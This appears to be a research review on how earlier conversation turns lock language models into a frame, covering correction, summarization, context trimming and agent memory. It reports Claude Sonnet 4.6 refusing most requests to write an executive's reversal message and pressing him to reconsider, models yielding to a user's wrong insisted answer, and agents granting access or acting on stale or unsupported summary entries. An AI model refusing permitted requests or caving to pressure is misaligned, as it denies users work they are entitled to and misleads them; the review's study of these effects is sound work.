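*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an earlier conversation can make a model resist a change. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing his removal of Alex, a senior technical employee. In some conversations he was sure he had been right, in some he wavered, and in others he came to regret it. He then changed direction and asked for a message to carry out the new decision, such as an email offering Alex the job back.

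| Model | Wrote a usable message |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 |

When the same request came with no earlier conversation, all five models that Yang tested this way (Gemini was no longer available) wrote the message every time. With the earlier conversation, Claude resisted both bringing Alex back and ruling out a return for good, so a fixed opinion about Alex doesn't explain its behaviour. It usually held the message back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider.

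Models that wrote the message often kept the old view too. When the executive then asked whether he should hear anything else, the models gave a view based on the earlier discussion in 268 of 270 cases. GPT-5.5 did so every time, although it had never refused a request. A model's compliance with a request is therefore weak evidence that it has revised its view.

The executive had offered no new facts to justify his reversal, and a good adviser might have asked what had changed, so keeping the old view wasn't necessarily an error. Yang also compared ten rounds about Alex only with no conversation at all, not with ten rounds about something else, so the effect could come from length. But the models referred to the executive's own earlier statements, which makes the content a more likely cause. Shnaidman's tests also suggest that content matters more than length, since equally long neutral conversations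 left almost no residual gap. When Shnaidman shuffled the answer options after a repair, models still tended to choose the wrong answer the user had argued for, even when its letter had changed.

The best evidence that resistance to revision keeps growing comes from AI agents, which act repeatedly in an environment. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, compared agents in identical situations and found that those with longer histories copied their own earlier responses more. But a longer history also contains more of those responses, so repeated behaviour explains the result at least as well as length does. Agents can also copy earlier actions without rejecting evidence against a belief.

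Other comparisons, including the one in *AMEL*, found no growth. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, found no reliable difference between shorter and longer conversations for any of 11 models. But its conversations had only 5 to 11 turns, and 38 of the 200 had more than six, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Any future test should also control reply length. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a user challenged the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when replies were limited to 96 tokens and 43.2% when the limit was 1,024. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the average length of attempts at text questions fell from 86 characters to 57 by the tenth attempt. If replies get shorter late in a conversation, a model may revise less because it has less room to reason, even if its assumptions are no more firmly fixed.

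There is little evidence that conversation length itself makes a frame harder to revise. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that some models give up a frame less readily after frame-bearing turns than in a fresh conversation. This effect can appear early, and most of the evidence suggests that it then levels off, though Wan and colleagues' result leaves open the possibility that each further frame-bearing turn adds to it. None of these studies kept the length fixed, varied the number of frame-bearing turns and then presented the same good evidence against the frame, so the fourth premise remains unproven as stated.

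## Asking for a correction within the conversation

The shop owner could try to undo the price diagnosis by objecting to it. Researchers who study everyday talk call this repair, which means flagging a problem in a conversation and fixing it. The problem is often a slip, a misheard word or a misunderstanding, but people also repair remarks that contained no error.

### Who flags the problem and who fixes it

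In 1977, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks sorted conversational repairs by who flags the problem and who fixes it. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) apply this scheme to chat models in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* In the table, the speaker is whoever wrote the words that caused the problem.

| Who flags it | Who fixes it | In the shop conversation |
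|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | The owner writes, "It's the prices. Well, I suspect it's the prices." |
| Listener | Speaker | The model asks, "What makes you think it's the prices?" and the owner answers, "It's only a guess." |
| Speaker | Listener | The owner writes, "People fill a basket and then leave, I forget the term," and the model supplies "cart abandonment". |
| Listener | Listener | The model writes, "You haven't raised prices in two years, so they probably aren't the cause." |

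People generally prefer to fix their own words and to do it soon, so a listener who notices a problem often asks a question and lets the speaker correct it.

The third turn matters because the first speaker has seen how the other person understood them and can correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the owner writes that the prices are probably too high, and the model replies, "Let's treat this as a pricing problem." The owner can then say, "No, I meant that prices are one possibility." Nothing depends on the misunderstanding yet, but by turn 25 a discount scheme does. In a 1992 paper, Schegloff called this position "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity [shared understanding] in conversation" (quoted in Bensen, 2026, *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*).

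The third turn helps with misunderstandings but not with mistakes both sides share. If the owner meant that prices were the cause, the model understood correctly and the owner has no reason to object at turn 3. Once the checkout news arrives, someone has to take back a claim both sides had accepted.

The owner could do this with a retraction ("I was wrong about the prices"), a reset ("Ignore what I said about the prices") or a challenge ("Are you sure it's the prices?"). They could also ask for a review: "List everything we've assumed about why sales are falling, say what supports each assumption, and check each one against the checkout news." A review could also reveal the unstated assumption that customers can complete a purchase. Researchers have tested the first three on models, using factual questions and maths problems, but they did not test this kind of review in the studies described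 here.

### How models respond to "Are you sure?"

Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models 2,511 maths problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. They followed each reply with "Are you sure?", a version of that question that named the model's answer, or "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems.

The unsolvable problems tested whether models start a repair themselves. In one, Faye puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied the numbers and answered −96. The models recognized that a problem had no answer in only 18% (DeepSeek) to 45% (Phi-4) of cases.

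Models often mentioned the flaw in an unsolvable problem but gave a number anyway. Among wrong answers to these problems, the share that mentioned the flaw ranged from about 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude. These figures are rough because the classifier behind them was only 75% accurate. The shop model could similarly acknowledge the broken checkout and go on planning discounts.

The next table shows how the models responded when the user started the repair. The ranges cover the different follow-up questions.

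| Model | Kept right answers to solvable problems | Corrected wrong answers to unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 34.0–45.9%, but 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?" |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2% | About 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 56.6–69.1% | 45.3–52.4% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 hardly ever dropped a right answer, but they also corrected few wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected about half of its wrong answers but dropped at least 31% of its right ones. The figures for DeepSeek and Mistral are less certain because the paper reports lower overall accuracies after the follow-ups (37% and 40% on solvable problems) than these rates imply.

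Claude had the best balance as long as the user didn't suggest an answer. When the user suggested 36, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. The paper's description of Claude as a "second-guesser" therefore fits the unsolvable problems much better than the solvable ones. The suggestion hardly affected GPT-4o.

None of the follow-ups contained evidence, and none of the five models reliably corrected its wrong answers while keeping its right ones. The follow-ups came straight after the first answer, so the results don't show whether a longer conversation makes correction harder.

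Lachenmaier and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people usually give up after one or two clarifying questions, whereas models ask more of them as a conversation goes on. This doesn't fit the simple view that models check less over time, although many of their questions are too generic to reveal the problem.

### Checking the transcript for altered claims

A user can ask for a correction only if they notice the problem. Bensen describes cases in which a model changes the meaning of what the user said while restating it, then presents the new version as already agreed. In one coding session, a user needed to get away from a software framework that day but planned to return and unify it someday. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today," and then ruled out any "later we'll unify". Bensen interprets this as turning a postponed commitment into something to avoid.

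In the shop example, the model could restate the owner's "The prices are probably too high" at turn 9 as "As you said, customers find the prices too high." A wrong reply normally reveals a misunderstanding, but this one looks like agreement. If the owner doesn't object, later messages will rely on the stronger claim, and the owner will have to challenge something the model treats as settled.

The original message is still in the transcript, so someone can compare it with the current assumption. The owner might write, "I said the prices were *probably* too high. What has made us certain since then?" Bensen argues that developers should treat the transcript as a record to check and maintain, and plans to publish a method for doing so. Nobody has yet tested whether quoting the original wording gets a model to revise the assumption.

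Models may not notice such changes themselves. Bensen showed the coding exchange to models from ten families in 40 sessions, and none identified the reversal without help. But this is weak evidence, because it concerns a single exchange from Bensen's own chats, and Bensen judged all the replies and revised the prompts during the study. The models may also have reasonably interpreted the exchange to mean that the plan for that day should leave unification out.

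### Taking back a wrong claim

Shnaidman ran a much larger test of whether a user can undo the effect of a wrong claim. It used seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Each model answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, giving 14 model-benchmark pairs.

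The user argued for a wrong answer in three increasingly confident messages, from "I think the answer might be" to "The correct answer is definitely". The user then suggested that the model might ignore this preference, and after that tried one of several stronger repairs. For example, when asked who makes the best burgers, Qwen2.5-1.5B normally answered that people disagree. After the user argued for McDonald's and then asked the model to ignore that, its answer was still McDonald's.

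The table shows how many of the 14 pairs returned to their clean behaviour, which is how the model answered when nobody had argued for the wrong answer.

| Repair | What the model reads | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The full history and a request to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| Retraction | The full history and "I was wrong earlier" | 2 |
| Stronger instruction | The full history and a system message warning about unsupported user claims | 2 |
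| Self-verification | The full history and a request to check the options internally | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A note that some options came up and no user claim counts as evidence | 11 |
| Rebuilt task | The question and options, with the user's claims left out | 12 |
| Removed history | None of the earlier conversation | 14 |

These counts understate how much verbal repair helped, because the standard for full recovery was strict. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.096 in clean conversations, 0.926 under pressure and 0.107 after a reset. On MMLU-Pro, the probability fell less after a reset, from 0.971 to 0.343, compared with 0.081 in clean conversations. The reset may have worked better on TruthfulQA because the model was more likely to know the answers.

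After a reset, the residual gap averaged 0.303 across the 14 pairs. It was highest for Gemma-2-2B on MMLU-Pro, at 0.734, and lowest for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, at −0.058, which means Llama was slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer than if nobody had mentioned it.

To see how much was left to undo, Shnaidman mixed each model's scores for the answer options after a reset with its clean scores:

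mixed scores = (1 − α) × scores after the reset + α × clean scores

At α = 0, the model answers as it did after the reset, and at α = 1 it answers as in a clean conversation. The smallest α that brought the answers close to normal averaged 0.336 on TruthfulQA and 0.608 on MMLU-Pro. This value only measures severity, since the clean scores aren't available in a real conversation.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

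Neutral conversations of the same length left an average gap of only −0.007. Even among the third of wrong answers least plausible to the models, the average probability rose from 0.0001 in clean conversations to 0.230 after pressure and a reset.

Shnaidman also had the user argue for the right answer and then ask for a reset. The models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.755 and the originally chosen wrong answer 0.053. They may have kept leaning towards whichever answer the user had argued for, since insistence did not simply make them less accurate.

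Another control tested whether mentioning the wrong answer was enough to cause the gap.

| What came before the reset | Residual gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| A quotation of the claim, with a warning that it isn't evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the answer | 0.165 |
| The user argues for the answer | 0.303 |

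Mentioning the answer accounted for part of the effect, but arguing for it had a much larger effect. Even saying that an answer was wrong made it slightly more attractive. A correction that names the wrong assumption might therefore slightly reinforce it, although this control didn't test naming it after pressure.

For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the user's three arguments one at a time, starting with the firmest. The average gap fell from 0.462 with all three to 0.408 with two, 0.278 with only the mildest, and 0.001 with none. The mildest argument alone therefore produced about 60% of the gap, and each firmer one added less than the one before.

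This fits the earlier findings that a conversation's effect appears early and then levels off. But the estimates are imprecise because they rest on five pairs, and three arguments are too few to show what would happen after twenty.

### Adding trusted evidence

The models' accuracy averaged 0.368 after a reset alone and 0.929 when the user also gave evidence labelled as trusted, even though the full history stayed in the context. With the evidence, the models chose the answer the user had argued for in 4.3% of cases, down from 41.2%. Accuracy rose on both benchmarks, from 0.515 to 0.956 on TruthfulQA and from 0.221 to 0.903 on MMLU-Pro.

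So these models could still revise an answer without deleting the conversation, which counts against a strong form of lock-in. But Shnaidman took the evidence from the benchmarks' reference answers, so the models had little to work out. The checkout news is less direct, because the shop model has to connect the fault with the fall in sales.

The study also doesn't test a model that reads the same evidence in a conversation without the earlier pressure, so the result shows that evidence helps but not whether the pressure weakened its effect. If accuracy in that condition were also about 0.93, the pressure would have stopped mattering once the evidence arrived. If it were 0.99, the pressure would still be lowering accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

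There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to current chat models. The models were small and dated from 2024, and the user followed a script. Shnaidman scored only the letter each model would choose next, so a model asked to verify its answer could not write out its reasoning. Self-verification might work better in an ordinary chat. In some exploratory tests with open-ended answers, the effects were weaker and varied more between models.

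The study also can't separate the effect of the user's claims from that of the model's own replies. The shop owner can write "I was wrong about the prices," but a dozen of the model's messages about pricing remain in the transcript. The experiments didn't test a fuller retraction, with the user also acknowledging that the model's replies relied on the mistake.

### Finding where the conversation went wrong

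A retraction only helps if someone knows which claim to retract. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for finding the exchange that a model misinterpreted. Loci treats each exchange as ruling out some of the things a user might want. When the user rejects the model's proposal, Loci estimates which exchange probably ruled out what the user wanted.

The score for an exchange is the total probability of the possibilities it excludes:

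score = Σ b(x) × (1 − k(x))

Here b(x) is the probability of possibility x after the rejection, and k(x) is 1 if the exchange keeps x and 0 if it excludes x.

In a simplified shop example, suppose the only possible causes are prices, the checkout and low traffic, all equally likely at first. The agreement at turn 2 excludes the checkout and low traffic. At turn 8, the owner reports steady visitor numbers, which also excludes low traffic. Then a price cut fails to help, so prices are not the cause.

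If each exchange has a 90% chance of being right, the checkout has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 because it conflicts only with turn 2. Low traffic conflicts with both turns, so its weight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the checkout a probability of 90% and low traffic 10%. Turn 2 excluded both explanations, so it scores 1.0, while turn 8 excluded only low traffic and scores 0.1. The model should therefore reconsider turn 2.

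Loci keeps an interpretation with a low score, asks the user to confirm one with a medium score, and deletes one with a high score. Deleting an interpretation by mistake loses useful information, and asking about every one wastes the user's time.

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a version of Twenty Questions in which they planted misinterpretations. At the highest error rate, the exchange that Loci ranked as most suspect was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method.

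The researchers then let Llama-3.1-8B play the games and make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, games using Loci took another 8.1 interactions on average to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 when restarting from scratch. The gap was smaller in conversations about hotels and similar bookings, where restarting took 3.2 interactions and Loci 2.6, probably because users had only a few requirements to repeat.

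Llama was worse than Loci at finding Llama's errors. With the same repair procedure, recovery took 41.1% fewer interactions using Loci's rankings than using Llama's. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misinterpretations also affected Llama's diagnosis. That would be a problem for the shop owner's request for a review, because the reviewing model has read the whole conversation about prices. But Llama may just be poor at this kind of diagnosis, in which case a fresh copy might have done no better.

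Research also shows that models often can't correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. The owner therefore has a reason to point to the price diagnosis instead of just asking whether everything is right.

Loci has only been tested on misread requests, and the user always had a fixed goal from a known list. In the shop example, the owner may have been wrong even if the model understood them perfectly. The owner may also be unable to confirm whether prices are the cause. The method can't recover a cause that isn't on the list, so it would help only if someone had thought to include the checkout.

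### Reminders inserted into long chats

A company can also try to correct a long conversation by inserting text automatically. Anthropic's *System Prompts* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 say that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations" and that Anthropic may add a reminder to the end of the user's message. They tell Claude to follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise carry on normally.

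Anthropic still uses the reminder. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, states that the reminder is meant to help Claude keep its instructions over long conversations. It is therefore meant to prevent forgetting, which is a different problem from framing lock-in. The prompt also tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, because users can add tags that falsely claim to come from Anthropic.

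Parts of the reminder could still affect a shared frame. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, the writer Bernard Fitzgerald quotes a version that tells Claude to avoid opening with praise, watch for signs of mental illness and point out flaws in doubtful theories. An instruction like this might lead the shop model to question the price diagnosis, but it doesn't mention prices or supply any evidence. It could just as easily make the model criticize the discount scheme while still treating high prices as the problem.

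Fitzgerald objects that the reminder makes Claude switch abruptly from collaborator to critic, whatever the conversation is about. Users could read the reminder in Claude's visible reasoning, and he says this made them feel watched and distrusted. He quotes one user whose long chats all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. He wants Anthropic to remove the reminders and rely on training and safeguards that users don't see.

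*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary written when Anthropic gave Claude a memory, also argues that inserted text won't work, and that it damages trust and makes the conversation unpleasant. The writer thinks Anthropic should end the chat instead if it is worried enough about misuse, but concedes that people inside the company may know more about whether such measures are needed.

These accounts show that some users strongly disliked the reminders, but not how common this reaction was. Fitzgerald relies on his own chats and on users' reports, and the commentary relies partly on Claude's opinion of the practice. None of these sources, including Anthropic's prompts, shows whether Claude became better or worse at revising assumptions. A proper test would run the same long conversations with and without the reminder, and then introduce both strong and weak evidence against what the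 participants had agreed.

### When a verbal repair is worth trying

A verbal repair is most promising when it names the doubtful assumption, brings evidence and comes early. The support for these three features varies.

| Feature | In the shop | Has anyone tested it on models? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the assumption | "We assumed that high prices caused the drop." | Partly. In the maths tests, naming the model's answer helped Mistral-7B more than a bare "Are you sure?" but made little consistent difference for the other models. |
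| Brings evidence | "The checkout broke in the month when sales began to fall." | Yes, on small models, with evidence taken from the reference answers. |
| Comes early | The owner objects at turn 3, before planning any discounts. | Not directly. Fewer arguments for a wrong answer left a smaller gap after a reset, but nobody varied when the repair came. |

The studies of people described earlier disagree about timing, but an early repair at least leaves less work to redo.

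At turn 25, the owner could combine the other two features with a request for a fresh assessment: "We assumed that high prices caused the drop, but the checkout has been failing for half of all visitors since the month it began. Which cause does the evidence favour now, and does the discount scheme still make sense?" The question about the discount scheme matters because a model can change its diagnosis without changing the work that depended on it.

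But the owner has to suspect that the diagnosis is wrong before writing that message. In the original conversation, the owner only reports a fault and doesn't connect it with sales, so the model would have to start the correction itself. In the maths tests, even the best model recognized fewer than half of the problems that had no answer.

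## Summarizing, trimming or restarting the context

When the shop owner objects to the price diagnosis, the old messages stay in the context. The owner or the chat software can instead remove or summarize them. In Shnaidman's tests, removing the earlier conversation restored normal answers in all 14 pairs of model and benchmark, and a neutral summary did so in 11. But cutting text can also remove points that the two sides had good reason to agree on.

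| Change | What happens to the price frame | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's requirements | The old replies stay, and the restatement may repeat the owner's suspicion | Nothing, but the context gets longer |
| Summarize the model's replies | It survives if the summaries mention it, perhaps in firmer words | Doubts, and details such as the margin calculations |
| Omit the model's replies | The model's agreement disappears, but the owner's remark about prices stays | The draft discount scheme and any warnings the model gave |
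| Keep only recent turns | The original guess disappears, but the recent work on discounts still implies it | Early facts, such as when sales began to fall |
| Start a new chat | It disappears unless the owner's new message brings it back | Everything the owner doesn't repeat |

### Restating the requirements

Laban and colleagues tried having the simulated user repeat every detail at the end, or repeat all the details so far in each new message. Both methods helped, but the models still did worse than when they got everything in one message.

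Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, combined a restatement with a fresh start. Their system, also called ERGO, resets the conversation when the model suddenly becomes less certain of its words. It measures uncertainty as entropy. If P(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, then

entropy = −Σ P(v) × ln P(v)

where the sum covers every possible next token. If the model gives two words 50% each, the entropy is about 0.69, and if it gives them 90% and 10%, about 0.33. ERGO averages this over all the tokens in a reply and compares the result with the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a set amount (0.3 for GPT-4o, 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B), it triggers a reset.

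The model then rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request. A new copy of the model answers that request without seeing the conversation, and the chat continues from that answer. ERGO discards the model's earlier replies. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that this can lose important context when those replies introduced ideas or reasoning that the user relies on.

The table gives average scores on five kinds of task. One of them, writing captions for tables, has low scores throughout and pulls down all the averages.

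| How the model got the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces, with no restatement | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| In pieces, with each message repeating all earlier details | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| In pieces, with one restatement at the end | 57.7% | 66.3% |
| In pieces, with ERGO | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| All in one message | 73.8% | 79.2% |

Resets can't explain all of ERGO's gain. GPT-4o triggered a reset about once every 51 pieces, and a task had about six pieces, so at most 12% of its conversations (6/51) included a reset. Even if every reset had turned a score of 0 into 100, the average would have risen by only 12 points, but the table shows a rise of 24. Khalid and colleagues took the comparison scores from Laban and colleagues' earlier runs, so some other difference between the two sets of runs probably accounts for part of the gain. The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are also larger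 than resets alone could produce.

A smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing because it compares different reset rules. On 50 tasks that required calls to software tools, ERGO's resets raised the score by 12.5 points. Resetting after every five pieces raised it by 8.5 points and resetting at random by 4.5, although both used more resets than ERGO.

ERGO would help in the shop example only if the news about the checkout made the model less certain. A model that confidently treated the checkout fault as a detail of the pricing plan would never trigger a reset, even though its lock-in would be the most serious. A reset would also keep the owner's remark that the prices are probably too high, and the rewritten request might drop the "probably".

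The owner can do by hand something similar to what Liu and colleagues' mediator did automatically. In a new chat, the owner might write: "Sales began to fall in March. My rivals charge about a fifth less. Since March, the checkout has failed for half of all visitors. What is the most likely cause?" This message gives the facts without a diagnosis. Opening with "Help me fix my prices" would bring back the assumption that prices are the problem. Morosini and colleagues' method for finding misread exchanges is a compromise between continuing and restarting, since it deletes only the interpretations it flags as possibly wrong.

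### Shortening or omitting the model's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a conversation a model needs to see. They took real chats from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, wrote replies from the full transcript and from shortened versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

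Models often did as well or better with one-sentence summaries of their earlier replies than with the full transcript. Their new replies were also about 25% shorter, because models that could see their old replies in full tended to repeat them. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well. Omitting all the models' replies lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. The one-sentence summaries and the latest exchange each used about an eighth as much context as the full transcript.

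These results don't transfer easily to the shop. In the chats that Huang and colleagues studied, 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own, but most of the owner's later messages build on earlier ones. The judge also rated general quality, not whether a model revised an assumption when it should have. And because the summaries kept the user's messages in full and recorded each reply, they would have kept a shared frame too.

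The researchers also looked for context pollution, in which errors or habits from a model's earlier replies spread into later ones. In one chat, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The UMAP code had used the Jaccard metric to measure how similar two items are. The model carried this metric over to the t-SNE code, where it caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when its context didn't include the earlier reply.

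Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for such problems and flagged 104 (14.3%). In 39 of the flagged replies (about 5% of all 729), GPT-5.2 had followed an assumption, storyline or way of doing the task from an earlier reply when the user's latest message called for something else. Huang and colleagues call this intent override, and it is the closest match to framing lock-in. They checked only some of the flagged cases by hand.

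They then replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages of the same length in 96 of the flagged cases, and the pollution disappeared from every one. This shows that the length of the history was not enough to cause it. But the pollution was almost certain to disappear, since the passages contained no earlier code or assumptions to carry over. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text", so it apparently took the random text to be its own.

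Omitting replies can remove useful agreement as well as errors. Suppose the shop model had asked whether every discount should leave a margin of at least 30%, and the owner had answered "Yes, always." If the software deletes the question, the model can't tell what the owner agreed to. *Hy-MultiTurn* found that models kept track of easily missed constraints better when the history included GPT-5.5's replies. The benefit vanished when the researchers removed those replies, probably because good replies had restated the constraints.

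### Clearing old turns

Agents that take many steps build up long histories of their own actions, which they tend to imitate. Wan and colleagues call this tendency conversational inertia. When they examined which earlier tokens influenced each new one, they found a diagonal pattern. While writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, a model gave extra weight to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, the total weight on the model's own replies rose, while the weight on the incoming messages stayed about the same.

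Their remedy lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then clears all but the latest. They compared this with three alternatives in eight environments, including mazes, games and simulated shopping.

| What the agent reads | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| The latest six rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| A history that is cleared periodically | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
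| The same, plus summaries of the cleared rounds | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

Adding summaries brought no overall benefit. Wan and colleagues conclude that when summarizing helps an agent, it does so mostly by clearing the old text rather than through the summary's content.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) got very different results with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on tasks that involved several simulated apps. The agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with its full history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% when it kept just the most recent part of its history. On the hardest tasks, keeping only the recent part cut its success rate from 69.8% to 18.5%.

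The tasks may explain the difference. In a maze or a game, the latest observation often shows most of what the agent needs, but an agent working across several apps may need a name or password it found twenty steps earlier. The models also differ, since Wan and colleagues tested small or old ones. Even in those tests, GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history in two of the eight environments.

Keeping only the last six turns of the shop conversation would delete early facts that matter later, such as the month when sales began to fall. It would also delete the owner's "probably" but keep several messages about discounts, which make sense only if price is the problem.

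### How a summary can turn a guess into a fact

Agent systems usually instruct the model summarizing a conversation to include more than a record of what happened. Min and Chen collected 29 sets of such instructions from widely used systems, and 21 of them required decisions or next steps. The model therefore has to infer where the task stands, and an agent that reads the summary later can't tell these inferences from established facts.

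They then checked 26,881 entries in summaries written with the instructions of one popular system, OpenClaw. An entry counted as supported if it came from the apps' output or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact details such as names and numbers were unsupported, compared with 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of to-do items. These figures are upper limits because the model judging the entries tended to be strict. The user's original request also didn't count as a source, so a to-do item that repeated it could count as unsupported.

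In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, 29 failed on an action that carried out an entry in a summary. Successful runs presumably followed their summaries too, so this count alone doesn't show that summaries cause failures. Deleting the unsupported entries provides better evidence, because it made agents 2.1% to 8.9% more reliable across repeated runs.

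A summary of the shop conversation might similarly give "finish the discount scheme" as the next step, which would be accurate at turn 24 but misleading at turn 25.

Losing a single word can also matter. *FACTWASH* (2026) uses the term factwashing for a rewrite that keeps a claim but drops the signs that it was uncertain or second-hand. An ordinary check for factual errors would miss this because the claim hasn't changed. Bensen described models doing something similar when they restate a user's words. The user's message is then still there to compare, but a summary may replace the original messages.

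In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how an agent acts on such claims. Each model read a note about the role of an employee called Alice, then decided which of her requests to grant. When the note gave her clearance as "admin", all five models granted 81% of the requests, although her real clearance was lower. When it described her as "probably" an admin, two Claude models granted none, and the other three models granted 24% to 40%. The shop owner's "probably" could make a similar difference.

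Kwon also gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations in which someone mentioned Alice's role in passing. Alice had since lost the role, but the conversations didn't include that news. Both products stored the role as a plain fact every time, and the agent then granted about 70% of her requests. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their records and the agent granted none. So these products can update a stored fact when they are given a correction, at least in a few short, constructed conversations.

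### Whether memory keeps track of what was agreed

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether assistants remember which of their own proposals the user accepted. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the history and changes the subject in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

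The researchers wrote 160 scenarios and scored assistants on pairs of histories that differed only in the user's response. An assistant got credit for a pair only if it acted when the user had accepted and asked when the user had not, so one that always acted or always asked would score zero.

Four models that could read the full history got 3% to 14% of the pairs right. With four different memory systems, their scores ranged from 0% to 23%. Being good at ordinary memory tasks didn't help much. One memory system scored 75% on a test of keeping facts about a user up to date, but only 11% on these pairs with the same model.

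In at least 71% of the failures with the full history, the models had the evidence about acceptance but didn't use it. Memory added to the problem. Chen and colleagues examined the records of two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

Real conversations are often less clear than the test. In WildChat, users gave no response to 24.3% of assistants' proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they agreed. The shop owner who asks for a margin calculation after the model has proposed a discount may have accepted the discount, or may only want to see the numbers.

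### Two summaries of the shop conversation

Suppose the software summarizes the shop conversation after turn 24, just before the owner mentions the checkout. A plain summary might read: "Sales fell because of price. The owner wants a discount scheme. The next step is to choose the size of the discount." A labelled summary would also record where each assumption came from.

| Assumption | Who proposed it | Evidence | Status |
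|---|---|---|---|
| Sales are falling | The owner, turn 1 | The owner's report | Accepted |
| High prices are the cause | The owner, turn 1, who said "probably" | The owner's suspicion; rivals charge less | Accepted as a working diagnosis |
| Customers can complete a purchase | Nobody | None | Assumed |
| A 20 percent discount is the right size | The model | Its margin calculations | Disputed by the owner, who finds it steep |

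A model that has read only the plain summary will treat the cause as already known when it gets the checkout news. In the labelled summary, the same news contradicts an assumption that has no evidence behind it, and the diagnosis next to it is marked as provisional. This only works if someone writes the third row, which states that customers could complete a purchase. Nobody in the conversation stated that assumption, and a model that has spent 24 turns on prices may not notice that everything depends on it.

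In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether labels survive when a model compresses its notes. Each of 60 claims appeared with its source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed eight notes into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved a claim's uncertain status 30.3% of the time with labels and 14.4% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed note longer didn't help.

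The labels did worst on claims whose sources disagreed, because a single source field had to hold two conflicting accounts. This is a problem for the "disputed" row. Giving each account its own entry might work better, but Kwon didn't test that.

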